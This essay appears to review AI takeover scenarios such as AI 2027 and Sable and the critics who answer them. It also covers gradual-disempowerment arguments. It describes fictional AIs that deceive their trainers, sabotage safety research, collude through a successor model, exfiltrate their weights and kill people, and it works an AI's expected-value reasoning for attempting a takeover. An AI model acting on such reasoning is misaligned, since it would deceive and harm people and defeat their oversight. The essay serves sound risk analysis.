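
Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, so no side could defeat all the others. He answered that only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans matter. That follows if all the AIs are on the same side. If half of the 300 million stayed loyal to people, the other half would face equally capable AIs and the people who control the electricity.

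A reader asked Karnofsky why AIs with different goals wouldn't compete with each other. He replied that the question was outside the scope of his argument. But he thought that if developers built all the AIs by very similar methods, the AIs were reasonably likely to share goals or find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans.

This is most plausible for copies of a single model, which start out identical. Even then, identical desires can conflict, as when two copies each want the highest score for their own work. Being identical also makes the copies vulnerable, since whatever developers learn by examining one applies to the others. But if a company uses some copies to monitor the rest, the monitors might be untrustworthy in the same way as the copies they watch.

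Cotra's story at least tries to explain where a shared hostile goal would come from. Developers train a model on many different tasks and reward it when people approve of the results. The model learns how its training works, what its trainers are like, and that deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Every copy inherits what the model has learned. Ricón granted that much would follow if the model understood its own situation, but he saw no reason for ordinary training to give it any concept of itself. That doubt is weaker today because developers routinely tell their models what they are, though a model that knows this may still have no wish to take over anything.

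Removing exotic technology also affects whether a hostile AI would attempt a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments rely heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily, in many different ways. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, carrying on with its work at 40, and getting caught at 0. With a 95% chance of success, trying has an expected value of 95, so the AI should try. With a 30% chance, the expected value is only 30, so the same AI should carry on working. A writer who replaces nanomachines with a long struggle over factories and data centres therefore makes the AI less likely to try, as well as less likely to succeed. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might still try, because it would have little to lose.

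The more copies the AIs rely on to overpower people, the harder it is to keep the plan secret. Suppose each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing something that exposes the plan. An operation the size of OpenAI's, with 100 years of work, would have a 99.99% chance of staying secret. A population of 300 million would expose itself about 300 times a year. For an even chance of staying secret for a year, each copy's risk would have to be around one in 430 million.

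That calculation is unfair to Karnofsky's scenario in one respect, because most of the AIs in it do nothing suspicious. They do their jobs and wait until joining a takeover looks safe, as potential rebels do before a revolution. Only the few preparing a headquarters would run much risk. But waiting makes coordination harder, because millions of copies that mustn't discuss the plan would all have to recognise the right moment and trust the others to act.

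Karnofsky expected some of the AIs to get caught. He imagined scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble, none serious enough to make the world stop using AI, and he noted that people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly. A reader replied that the defenders could also start fighting quickly and would have an unusually strong reason to unite. Much would depend on how a company responded to the first copy it caught. If it treated the incident as a fault, corrected it and kept the other copies running, 300 exposures a year might not stop the AIs.

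## How do detailed scenarios get from software to physical control?

In the most detailed takeover stories, people build most of the factories and weapons themselves, because they trust the AI that asks for them or badly need its help. Three long stories from 2025 differ in how this happens. In one, an arms race puts an AI in charge of robot factories. In another, an epidemic leaves governments dependent on the AI that caused it. In the third, the United States and China go to war.

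### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain almost month by month. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and co-author Scott Alexander came up with the hypnotic hum. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, and humanity loses in the one called "race".

In AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 by September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 has picked up goals its developers didn't intend, and an older model finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. In October a whistleblower goes to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to it instead of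 the company. In December senior politicians and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

Agent-5 still has no factories or weapons at that point. It gets them in 2028 by convincing the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries open special economic zones, where the government waives its rules and an AI plans production. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. People who have lost their jobs move there for high salaries, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. The factories make robots, which help build better factories, and by the end of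 the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate an end to the arms race. Both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a successor the two AIs designed together. It serves those AIs, though both countries believe it will want their nations to flourish. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

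Most of what people do in this story is ordinary. Officials fear a foreign rival, generals buy what seems to work, and investors chase high returns. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the zones to car factories that switched to making planes and tanks during the Second World War. They deliberately leave out irresistible persuasion. They aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, and they say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

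That last claim is too modest. In the story, Agent-5 does things no lobbyist could. Even people who suspect it often mellow after long conversations with it, and it manages mass unemployment so well that workers are happy to be replaced. But the basic mechanism is believable. As in the petition experiments, the AI is influencing people who already sympathise. They already wanted to beat China, and they come to rely on Agent-5 after it gives them excellent advice for months.

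Intelligence and industry both grow very suddenly. OpenBrain's models go from matching the best human coders in March 2027 to superintelligence in December, although the authors think progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. The zones reach a million new robots a month in the year they open. That is 22 times the rate in 2024, when the International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in the whole year.

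The authors estimate that a robot economy would then double about once a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with people. If robot production doubled yearly, the zones would have made about 32 million robots by mid-2030, or one for every 270 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that growth in their story speeds up by a factor of about 32 (1.5 orders of magnitude). That would cut today's doubling time from about twenty years to seven or eight months and raise the total to about 46 million robots. Neither total fits well with a robot economy that has spread over "large parts of the ocean", since well over a billion cars haven't filled the land. Mines and factories take up more room than robots, but either growth speeds up a great deal during 2029 or the description is less precise than the numbers around it.

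Exotic technology does return, mostly after the AI has won. The weapons of 2029 include swarms of insect-sized drones, and the biological weapons would have to do things that no known pathogen does. A note on growth rates suggests that the robot economy might eventually resemble an indigestible alga that covers the oceans in two months, an idea similar to diamondoid bacteria.

The takeover could happen without the alga, but it needs the deal between the two AIs, because otherwise each would face a well-armed rival with a good reason to warn people about it. The deal relies on a new AI that both sides can trust to carry out the compromise. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that building one is "impossible today" but will be easy once somebody works out how to give superintelligences chosen goals. This may be the most exotic technology the story depends on, and critics who look for nanobots are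 likely to miss it.

### An epidemic and a war

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a shorter story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and lets it work on famous mathematical problems overnight, using 200,000 processors. Sable reasons in a form its developers can't read and hides goals they would want to change. Later its copies smuggle the model out to computers that Galvanic doesn't control. Sable then makes money online and works through people who don't know what they are part of.

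A gang of very able criminals could have attempted everything Sable has done so far. The sudden step is an engineered disease that spreads around the world and gives huge numbers of people cancer. Governments turn to AI to find treatments and give it more and more processors, while robots take over the jobs of people who are sick or dead.

The epidemic is a cleverer plot device than the mail-order proteins because it weakens the opposition and gives the survivors a strong reason to build what Sable needs. However, the disease has to make governments desperate without stopping the power stations and chip factories. That would be hard to get right, since Sable can't test the disease on a whole population first. People would also have to keep trusting AI with biology during an epidemic that many of them would blame on a laboratory.

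The story then openly returns to exotic technology. With enough computing power, Sable makes itself far more intelligent and develops molecular machines, after which it no longer needs people. A reader who doesn't believe in the machines can still find the earlier part worrying, since Sable has robots and humanity is weakened before the machines appear. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one way things could go, not as a prediction of these particular events, and are confident only about how it ends.

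*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, begins in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. An AI company uses its models to train a much more powerful one, called U3, in a loop of self-improvement. Some people at the company worry that they can't follow U3's reasoning, but commercial and international competition pushes the company to continue. U3 keeps acting cooperatively while it forms its own goals, becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of its creators' computers. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare but doesn't expect AI to advance this fast.

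Apart from the pace, this first half is mostly ordinary. U3 then fabricates evidence that helps start a war between the United States and China, and it releases biological weapons during the fighting. Because the two countries' armies fight each other, U3 never has to defeat one itself. But the deception has to hold in both capitals, which have direct lines to each other for such emergencies. A war that big could also destroy the ports and chip factories U3 would need afterwards. The weapons belong to familiar categories, but as in *AI 2027*, the pathogens would have to work much better than any known one.

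### What the detail is for

Kokotajlo and colleagues make the common comparison between a superintelligence and a stronger chess player, who can be expected to win even if no one can predict the moves. They still describe the steps the AI might take. They write that if they had just claimed that a superintelligence would find a way to win, "much of the value of our project would be lost".

*AI 2027* says in its summary that very few people had even attempted to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. Its writers drafted one by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then threw it away and did it again. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on it. Its stated aim is predictive accuracy, and its dated claims let readers check later who was right. The whole move from software to physical control happens after the end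 of 2026, and *AI 2027* says its forecast is much less well grounded for that period than for the earlier one, where its writers could extend existing trends.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, later asked others to test their policies this way in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). The paper recommends that anyone with a proposal try to write a plausible story in which it makes things better, and check at each step whether everyone in the story is following their own interests. In the group's own draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. While writing it, the group noticed that neither country could verify that the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the technology needed didn't exist. The group then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

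The post acknowledges that detailed scenarios have drawbacks. Readers can't tell which details the writers are sure of, or which ones the story depends on, and may spend their time arguing about trivia. Being concrete can also make writers more confident while they remain confused about the parts they skipped. The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk may be that people fixate on one scenario, since even the best guess about the future may not be very likely.

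The post compares two invasion plans to show how much detail is enough. In the good plan, the general says which army group will take which beach, and by what date. In the bad one, everybody lands and drives towards the capital. By that standard, *AI 2027* is detailed enough about 2027, with numbers of copies, a committee and a close vote. For 2028 it gives one production figure and some reference points for growth, and its account of 2030 is much closer to the bad plan.

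### Moving the materials

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes science fiction, makes the sharpest complaint about this imbalance in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). The objection is similar to Ricón's from 2022. Kaveh says that people who predict extinction assume a superintelligence would have thousands of reasons to kill everyone and thousands of easy ways to do it, so they write tens of thousands of words about computer science and finish with "two or three vague paragraphs" about the killing.

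Kaveh thinks these writers treat the physical world like a hackable computer. They assume an AI could duplicate the world's supply chains overnight, or attack everywhere at once without anyone noticing its preparations. But hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. The essay also rejects the comparison with chess, because the physical world has bottlenecks that cleverness doesn't remove.

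The objection fairly describes the killing in *AI 2027*, which takes up two sentences. The expansion just before it seems to have the same problem. Over about three months, Consensus-1 tiles "the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". Covering just a tenth of Antarctica with panels weighing 10 kilograms per square metre would take about 14 billion tonnes of them, more than seven times the world's annual steel output. To do this in three months, the robots would have to produce finished panels about 30 times as fast, by weight, as people now produce steel, and then take them to Antarctica.

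The complaint is less fair to the two years before that. The AI converts existing factories, hires people, and trades with the rest of the economy rather than duplicating supply chains overnight. Most of its preparation isn't secret, because governments asked for the factories. Only the final weapon has to stay hidden, and by then no independent inspectors are left. If the robot economy grew at a tenth of the speed, the killing would come later, but the AI might control the same governments in the meantime, so a critic would have to explain what people would do with the extra years.

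Kaveh also asks why an AI would kill everyone, and the motive in the scenario is weak. Consensus-1 kills people because they are an impediment, yet a page earlier it has little trouble getting their permission to expand into the areas where they live.

In *AI 2027*, the factories are popular, so they don't have to be built in secret. Takeover is harder to explain without that popularity. The post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* accepts that an AI has to replace human workers with something, and imagines one that secretly rules a country through human puppets while it builds robots. The construction has to be quick and, at first, hidden, because this is when other countries could most easily destroy it, but speed and secrecy conflict. Taking over one country also gives other AIs time to take over others.

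Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different objection to the final attack in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the scenario assumes technology far beyond today's, but only one side seems to have it. If AI makes new diseases possible within a few years, it should also help people detect, block and treat them, so a biological attack is far from certain to succeed.

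Buterin's objection holds in any world where people have AIs that work for them. *AI 2027* removes that condition three years before the attack, when Agent-5 takes over the monitoring and wins the government's trust. By 2030 the defenders' AI and the attacker are the same system. The objection is therefore strongest against the merger of the American and Chinese AIs. If some countries or companies had kept independent systems, somebody might have noticed what the merged AI was making.

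### Taking over an army

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is by a former company commander in the US military. He takes recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and hacking companies seriously, but doubts that they lead to AI overthrowing governments by force. He thinks an AI would need hard power, meaning control over physical force such as weapons, armies and the factories that supply them. It could seize the weapons that armies already have, build its own, get armies to stand down through threats or persuasion, or combine these approaches.

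Seizing existing weapons looks hard because of how many there are and where they are. The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Most of its aircraft, ships, tanks and guns sit behind physical security, need human operators, and are not connected to the internet. Steckler, one of hundreds of commanders, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow software, not general-purpose models. A person still has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

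For an AI to take over such a force, the military would first have to replace much of it with machines that are still theoretical. Steckler thinks the military changes far too slowly for that. Some Army units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. He grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that an AI would have to overcome so many of them that the worst outcomes are improbable, and that the delay would give the world time to become more alert.

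Steckler is responding to people who expect the military to hand over control voluntarily. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who describes a future in which rogue AI agents control an AI company and all its new models, and governments and armies depend completely on those models. He also cites a LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (2026), as a summary of such stories. In them, the AI gains control without breaking into 750 bases, because the army buys robots, puts AI in charge of them, and learns too late that they don't obey the army.

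If robots could operate existing helicopters, nobody would have to scrap them. The post on robotic infrastructure predicts that humanoid robots will matter less as weapons than as operators of machinery built for people. Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, reported that the San Francisco company Foundation had released a video of its humanlike robot gingerly loading a mortar. One careful robot in a promotional video is a long way from a crew, let alone an army, but it suggests that the equipment Steckler describes may not always need human hands.

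But while some American soldiers were still on horseback, American factories raised their output of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. Armies change slowly in peacetime but sometimes very fast when they think they might lose, which is why the AIs in *AI 2027* invent a threat from the other side. Still, the increase in aircraft production took four years and a real war, and it relied on existing factories and designs that people understood. The scenario allows about one year, and the AI that wants the contract has partly made up the enemy's terrifying weapons, so some officers would surely ask for other evidence.

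Steckler also expects people to grow warier of AI as the years pass, whereas in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, people trust it more with each week that passes without a betrayal. Either could happen, because people who keep catching AIs misbehaving will react differently from people who see only cures and rising incomes. The incidents Steckler mentions support his expectation so far. But in the scenario, the committee votes to carry on despite a public warning, a leaked memo and an angry Congress.

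His three routes leave out pathogens. Attack helicopters can't stop an epidemic, so an AI that used a pathogen could avoid most of the obstacles he describes. But it would then need robots to replace the people who run the power stations, and robots take time to make.

### Would people hand things over quickly?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader argument about delay. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process in which organisations learn to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers, not just replace the steam engine. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people. On this view nobody would give an AI control of weapons or a power grid until it had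 proved itself for years in less important jobs.

If they are right, the events that *AI 2027* sets in 2028 can't happen that year. An expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* thought people were starting to realise "the enormous inertia in the real world". A long trial period, though, protects people only if the trials would reveal a hostile goal. An AI that was merely unreliable would probably fail some tests, but Agent-5 passes them all because it is waiting to act.

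Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many professionals, including doctors and lawyers, had started using chatbots at work within a couple of years, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. This is a good reply about advice but a weaker one about machinery, since a doctor can consult a chatbot in secret but a general can't secretly install one in a missile system. In *AI 2027*, officials first take advice from AI and then order the machinery, so informal use would matter even if formal adoption stayed slow.

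The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead compares AI to skilled, enterprising immigrants, who can join an economy straight away, while new technologies take decades. Immigrants find out what the work requires, learn it, and start businesses if nobody will hire them. He argues that a sufficiently general AI could do the same, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors.

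The comparison with immigrants explains why AI adoption might not follow the history of electricity. An AI that can run a company doesn't have to convince old companies to reorganise, because it can compete with them. But immigrants can do physical work themselves, and they usually have a legal right to sign a lease. An AI would need people or robots for physical work, and its factory would have to wait for concrete, permits and a grid connection like any other factory. Governments remove the permits in the special economic zones, but building the factory would still take time.

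### Could an AI kill everyone?

In a 2025 study, the research organisation RAND examined extinction separately from takeover. To test the claim that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, its researchers asked whether an AI could kill every human being using nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer (2025) explained the results for a general audience in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, under the line "A little math tells us it wouldn't be that easy".

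The main obstacle is that people are so numerous and widely spread. The researchers thought that even an all-out nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the population would leave about 800,000 people alive, so an AI would also have to find and kill the survivors. To change the climate, an AI would need industry on an enormous scale. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens or climate change, but they judged both extremely difficult and thought people would probably have time to notice and respond.

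They also listed what an AI would have to do in any of these cases: have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it without giving itself away, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. Kaveh's points about supply chains all apply to the last requirement.

These results weaken the last page of *AI 2027* more than the pages before it, because extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover. The 800,000 survivors in RAND's example would have no army, no chip factories and probably no way to reach each other. An AI with robots to maintain its computers could leave them alone.

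## Do stories of gradual loss of control avoid the leap?

Stories of gradual loss of control avoid the technological leap, but they usually replace it with a social one. People hand power to AI through many small, sensible decisions, and for years they don't take it back. Researchers call this loss of human influence gradual disempowerment. These stories don't need an AI to seize power, build a secret factory or hide a plot, and slow adoption of new technology only makes them longer. Several of the best-known examples still end in a sudden collapse.

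### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, wrote that failure would probably not come from a malicious AI surprising its creators. He described a picture he considered more realistic, in two parts.

The first part depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can test thousands of messages to see which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but nobody can find out by trial and error whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes people much better at meeting measurable targets, and those targets gradually stop matching what people care about. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while advisers fool them into thinking their money is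 changing the world.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people notice that the targets are flawed, and for a while they fix them. Then the system becomes too complicated for them, so they automate the fixing too, and that process is also built around something measurable. Some countries slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people can't agree on whether anything is wrong, partly because people really are getting richer. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control.

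The story in his second part ends abruptly. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wanted influence would perform well, since doing a good job is a good way to gain influence. If developers then give more responsibility to the systems that seem nice, they reward seeming nice. Occasionally a system misbehaves, as when an automated company runs off with the money. If people deal with these small failures efficiently, they may never face a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more. Eventually a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, which disrupts others. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from taking what they can than from behaving well, and people depend on them too much to recover.

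So only the "whimper" scenario is gradual throughout. Christiano also described a bloodless ending in which military leaders give an order one day and find that it has no effect.

Karnofsky left open how millions of AI copies could pick the same moment to rebel without discussing it. The bang solves this problem because the disaster serves as the signal, and each system responds separately. But the story still requires a great many systems to seek influence without anyone finding out in time. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce some such systems by default, but admitted that he didn't know how often. He also wrote that faster AI progress would bring his expectations closer to the sudden takeover he was trying to replace.

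### Companies that nobody steers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch also left out the influence-seekers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he told a story in which business software gets so good that managers automate their own jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities start trading with each other. Within a few years they no longer need human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Nobody can bring a successful antitrust case, because the legal test is whether consumers are worse off, and the firms' goods are very cheap.

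Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy. By the time people become certain that something is wrong, they depend on the factories, which are also well defended. The companies then gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told the story three ways. Managers automate first in one version, engineers in another, and in the third the banks keep up by automating themselves. The ending is the same each time because competition to produce more pushes everyone the same way, whoever goes first. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, in which the others carry on if something distracts one person, and the straggler catches up. Showing that one step would happen differently therefore does little to refute the story. But every version depends on governments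 failing to reduce the competition. In the third, some people ask for a shutdown, and governments conclude that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The owners are a weak point in Critch's story, because an automated company that did what its shareholders wanted could compete just as fiercely and then pay them the profits. He addresses this by giving the companies goals that nobody chose, left over from how their software was trained. His story depends on misaligned AI as much as Yudkowsky's does, although no AI in it needs to have ruling as a goal.

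Critch also wrote a fast version, which brings back exotic technology. In its second year, automated factories take about six hours to assemble, and each produces five more a day until its resources run out. Even if every factory lasted only one day, a single one would lead to nearly ten million after ten days. Critch noted that "gray goo", the old name for runaway self-copying nanomachines, is essentially the same idea at a smaller scale and a higher speed.

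### Damage that builds up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the contrast between sudden and gradual stories in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which hardly matter individually but do matter in total.

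Her example is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, nobody believes official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This scenario gets much of its plausibility from problems that already exist in milder forms. But it ends suddenly, with no AI in control, so it isn't really a takeover story. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. That explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why nobody would rebuild, and the world did recover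 from the disruption of COVID-19.

### What keeps institutions on people's side

The most detailed story of gradual loss of control has no such trigger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI improves in small steps and that no AIs conspire. They think institutions have served people as well as they have partly because of votes and laws, but in large part because institutions couldn't function without people.

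Companies need workers, so they pay wages. People spend the wages on things they want, which gives other companies a reason to make those things. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to keep the population healthy and educated. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Culture depends on people too, because ideas have had to spread through human minds. Beliefs that killed their followers, or left them unable to support themselves, tended to die out.

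AI weakens all of these ties if it does the work better and more cheaply. People without wages can influence the economy only through what they own or what someone gives them. Politicians ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, and AI does much of the work of carrying them out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that officials may come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk". AI also makes more of what people read and watch, and keeps more people company. Ideas can then spread widely even if they are bad for everyone who holds them.

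Today, people can use one institution to correct another. Voters can make governments regulate companies, and workers can put pressure on both by striking. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a loss of human influence in one area will instead spread to others. Suppose a company grows rich from automation and uses the money to lobby for looser rules. The looser rules allow more automation, which leaves more people without wages and gives politicians less reason to listen to them. Meanwhile, AI-made entertainment and news make the change seem normal, so fewer people demand tighter rules.

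AI could weaken the tie between a state and its citizens by reducing the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. For example, suppose a country has an income of $1 trillion a year, made up of $600 billion in wages and $400 billion in profits. A 30% tax on all income raises $300 billion, 60% of it from wages. If AI raises the country's income to $5 trillion but cuts wages to $100 billion, the same tax raises $1.5 trillion, only 2% of it from wages.

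If the government neglects schools and hospitals until workers earn 10% less, the lower wages alone reduce its revenue by 6% in the old economy and 0.2% in the new one. A general strike that stopped the old economy for a month would cost the government about 8% of a year's revenue, but in the new economy the machines would keep running and the strike would cost it about 0.2%. The government has lost its financial reason to look after its citizens, and they have lost a way to make it listen, even though nobody in the country has become hostile to them.

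By the same figures, the government could also treat people much better. Replacing all the lost wages would cost $500 billion, a third of its revenue. The old government's entire revenue would not have covered that.

Countries that live on oil money are the closest real-world comparison. *Position* (2026), which recommends a tax on AI use, warns that governments living on AI taxes would lose their incentive to look after citizens, as oil-funded governments can, and urges them to pass the tax before that happens. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies, and many of their citizens live comfortably with little say in politics, which illustrates disempowerment better than poverty would. Norway also has a lot of oil but is still a democracy,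 probably because it became one long before it found the oil. It isn't a full test, since Norwegians still work and pay income tax, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive large revenues that don't depend on citizens.

Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud goes further in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, arguing that people could lose control of the future even if every AI does what its operator wants. If so, solving the technical problem of giving AIs the right goals wouldn't be enough to keep people in control.

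### Would people really let it happen?

Most of this story consists of things that companies and governments already do. It is harder to believe that people would let it go on for decades and mostly watch, as they do in these stories. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this the centre of a detailed criticism of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He says that they describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process down.

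He lists several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is that people act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. Customers who think a bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, a public that expects AI to take its jobs could turn against AI before many jobs are lost.

People also organise against technology that threatens their work. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, in open conflict with radicals who have lost out from it. Personal relationships with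 AI could deepen the split, because some people will grow attached to AI companions and others will feel that machines are taking away their freedom.

Countries will differ too. The European Union has strong worker protections, China's government controls both companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI lightly. Jedlička doubts that these places would all end up in the same condition. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. A prediction that people will lose control could therefore lead them to act in ways that help prevent it.

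The complaint about passivity is fair to Kasirzadeh's example, in which the resistance is mostly riots after the blackout. It is less fair to Christiano and Critch, whose stories include popular movements for reform and demands for a shutdown, though they expect the resistance to fail. Kulveit and colleagues also expect it to fail, since in their story a state with AI police can defeat a revolution.

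Jedlička has good evidence that people will resist, but much less that they will win. The machine-breakers lost, and he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers did win limits on the use of AI, by withholding work that the studios still needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power, so resistance would have to succeed while employers and governments still depend on human work. A violent struggle over AI could also make things worse, because it might be the kind of shock that sets off Christiano's bang.

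Still, Jedlička is right that a gradual story needs a long run of failures. If people have a 10% chance each year of permanently reversing the trend, the chance that they fail for 20 years in a row is about 12%. If their chance is 2% a year, it is about 67%. Writers of gradual stories need to explain why the yearly chance would be so low, or why it would fall.

Differences between countries matter in a similar way, because humanity loses control only if every country gradually loses it. Christiano's and Critch's stories link the countries' fates, since a country that holds back on AI loses ground to its rivals. But a country can survive being poorer than its neighbours, so their argument is strongest for countries that fear attack.

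*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a reason why the yearly chance might fall. Each time officials leave people out of a decision, people get less practice at making that kind of decision. Eventually they can still vote but lack the expertise and standing to challenge what an AI recommends. Individuals do lose skills this way, as some people have lost the ability to find their way without a phone. It is less clear that a whole population would lose its political judgement like this, and the argument relies on a scenario of government around 2049 rather than a case where it happened.

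### Who keeps the money and the votes?

The best economic reply is that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted in August 2025, points out that people will still own the companies, the land and the computers. If AIs earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax away more than half of the rest. People with money would also decide what sort of culture sells, even if AI produces nearly all of it.

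The author then asks how the process could disempower the people at the top. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AIs are loyal and truthful, the AIs will warn them that they are about to lose control, and the group is small enough to reach a deal. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

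This is a strong reply to Duvenaud's claim about humanity as a whole, but it offers most people very little reassurance. Someone with no shares and no job depends on taxes and on a government willing to share them out. If a hundred families owned all the AI in a country, machines wouldn't have taken over, but most people's lives might be much the same as if they had.

The author also tries to make the strongest case for the other side and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies compete to sell AIs that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Customers prefer the ones that flatter them and play down future dangers. People come to think it is fine for AIs to spend resources on their own aims, and treat anyone who objects as insulting their way of life. Sensible people keep some control by investing, but their share keeps shrinking.

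The magic step in this version is cultural. Nothing in the story is physically difficult, and every attitude in it has some real counterpart, but a large majority of people across several rival blocs must hold all of these attitudes at once while their share of the world's wealth visibly declines. The AIs must also stay slightly misaligned for years. The author doubts this, because millions of very capable AIs would be working on the problem and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

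Political replies to the worry about gradual disempowerment rely on democracy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains. This alone doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who accept that people may keep voting but doubt that their votes will still decide much.

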